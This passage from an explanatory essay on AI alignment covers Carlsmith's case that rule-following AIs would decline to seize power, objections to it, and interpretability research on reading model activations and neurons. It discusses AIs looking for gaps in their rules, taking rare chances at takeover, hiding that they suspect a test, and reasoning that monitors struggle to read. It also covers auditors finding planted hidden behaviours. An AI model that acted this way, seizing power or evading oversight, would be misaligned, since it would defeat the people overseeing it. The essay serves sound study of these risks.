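The most serious is that an AI pursuing a long-term goal will look for ways around its rules. In the earlier calculation, the AI wouldn't try to take over despite an 80 per cent chance of success, because it would have had to lie. If it found a plan that was just as likely to succeed but involved no lying, trying would be worth 20 points. A capable AI might search for gaps in its own rules, whereas an ordinary photograph doesn't search for the classifier's mistakes. Making the rules stricter helps only up to a point, because an AI too averse to breaking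 them might be useless.

The rules might also stop applying properly as the AI learned more. If its concept of lying depended on an outdated understanding of the world, the concept might no longer refer to anything clear once that understanding improved. Carlsmith also takes seriously the possibility that obedience is unnatural for a very intelligent mind, so that developers would always be struggling against a tendency towards independence.

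He also concedes that AIs need to be far more reliable than image classifiers. A classifier that sorts 99.9 per cent of new photographs correctly is excellent, but an AI that refused 99.9 per cent of 10,000 real opportunities to seize power would still take ten of them. With AIs of moderate ability, he hopes that the many copies that behave well could help people deal with the few that don't, but this wouldn't help if one copy could take over alone.

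Alien motives make all this harder, because people can't easily predict how an unfamiliar concept will apply to a new case. His argument also doesn't cover an AI that behaves well in training only to mislead people. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations unlike its training, just because it was more intelligent and had more options. Carlsmith replies that developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no chance to do serious harm, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. That would remove one large source of unfamiliar situations, but the tests would have to seem real to the AI, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested.

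Conitzer's ant example raises another difficulty. An AI can reject every option that amounts to seizing power only if that concept fits the options it has. The concept seems likely to fit for an AI somewhat more capable than people, but this is much less certain for one whose plans are as far beyond people as an anteater farm is beyond ants. Carlsmith's hopes are mainly for AIs of moderate ability, which could help with alignment research. He says that if current methods normally produce alien motives, this is "an extremely scary situation", and he wants people to find a better approach before anyone builds a superintelligence.

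### Reading goals from inside a network

If people can't infer an AI's goals from its design or behavior, they might find them by examining the network itself, an approach called interpretability. Researchers can record all the activity in a network as it runs, but the record is just long lists of numbers.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain a network completely, by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they work together. This proved difficult, and in December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

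One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning to be harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models misbehave, which often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

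Translating a network's activity into words has been more successful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model. The first copy describes a pattern of activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the pattern from those words alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction close to the original, so the description has to contain useful information about the pattern.

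The researchers used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and confirmed their findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without seeing the data used to misalign the model.

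The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative anyway, but the second copy could in principle learn to extract information from a sentence that would mislead a human reader. Lindsey sees improving, evaluating and deploying methods for inspecting a model's activity directly as more urgent because of the concern that written reasoning will reveal less.

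An accurate translation of a model's passing thought might show that the model suspects a test or plans to cheat, which is very useful to know. But a passing thought doesn't state a final goal, so the translation would not necessarily show what the model would pursue in a new situation. An inexpressible goal would be even harder to identify, because the tool can describe it only in words that people already have.

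There is some evidence that today's networks mostly use concepts people can recognise. Researchers long believed that many neurons, the small units that make up a network, mixed unrelated ideas. One famous neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that the confusion came mostly from ordinary flaws in early networks and in the tools for studying them. In an image network with a better design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, whereas almost none were in the original. Cammarata thinks people can now understand most neurons even in very large models, but calls this a working hypothesis. Carlsmith warns that researchers are more likely to find the concepts they already know, though this is less of a problem for a study that checks nearly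 every neuron in a layer.

Understanding neurons doesn't by itself reveal a network's goals, because those depend on how large numbers of neurons work together. But it can help people find particular faults. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning helped auditors discover hidden behaviours. Researchers had planted those behaviours so they could check the auditors' findings. If a goal had arisen by accident, nobody would have a correct answer to check against.
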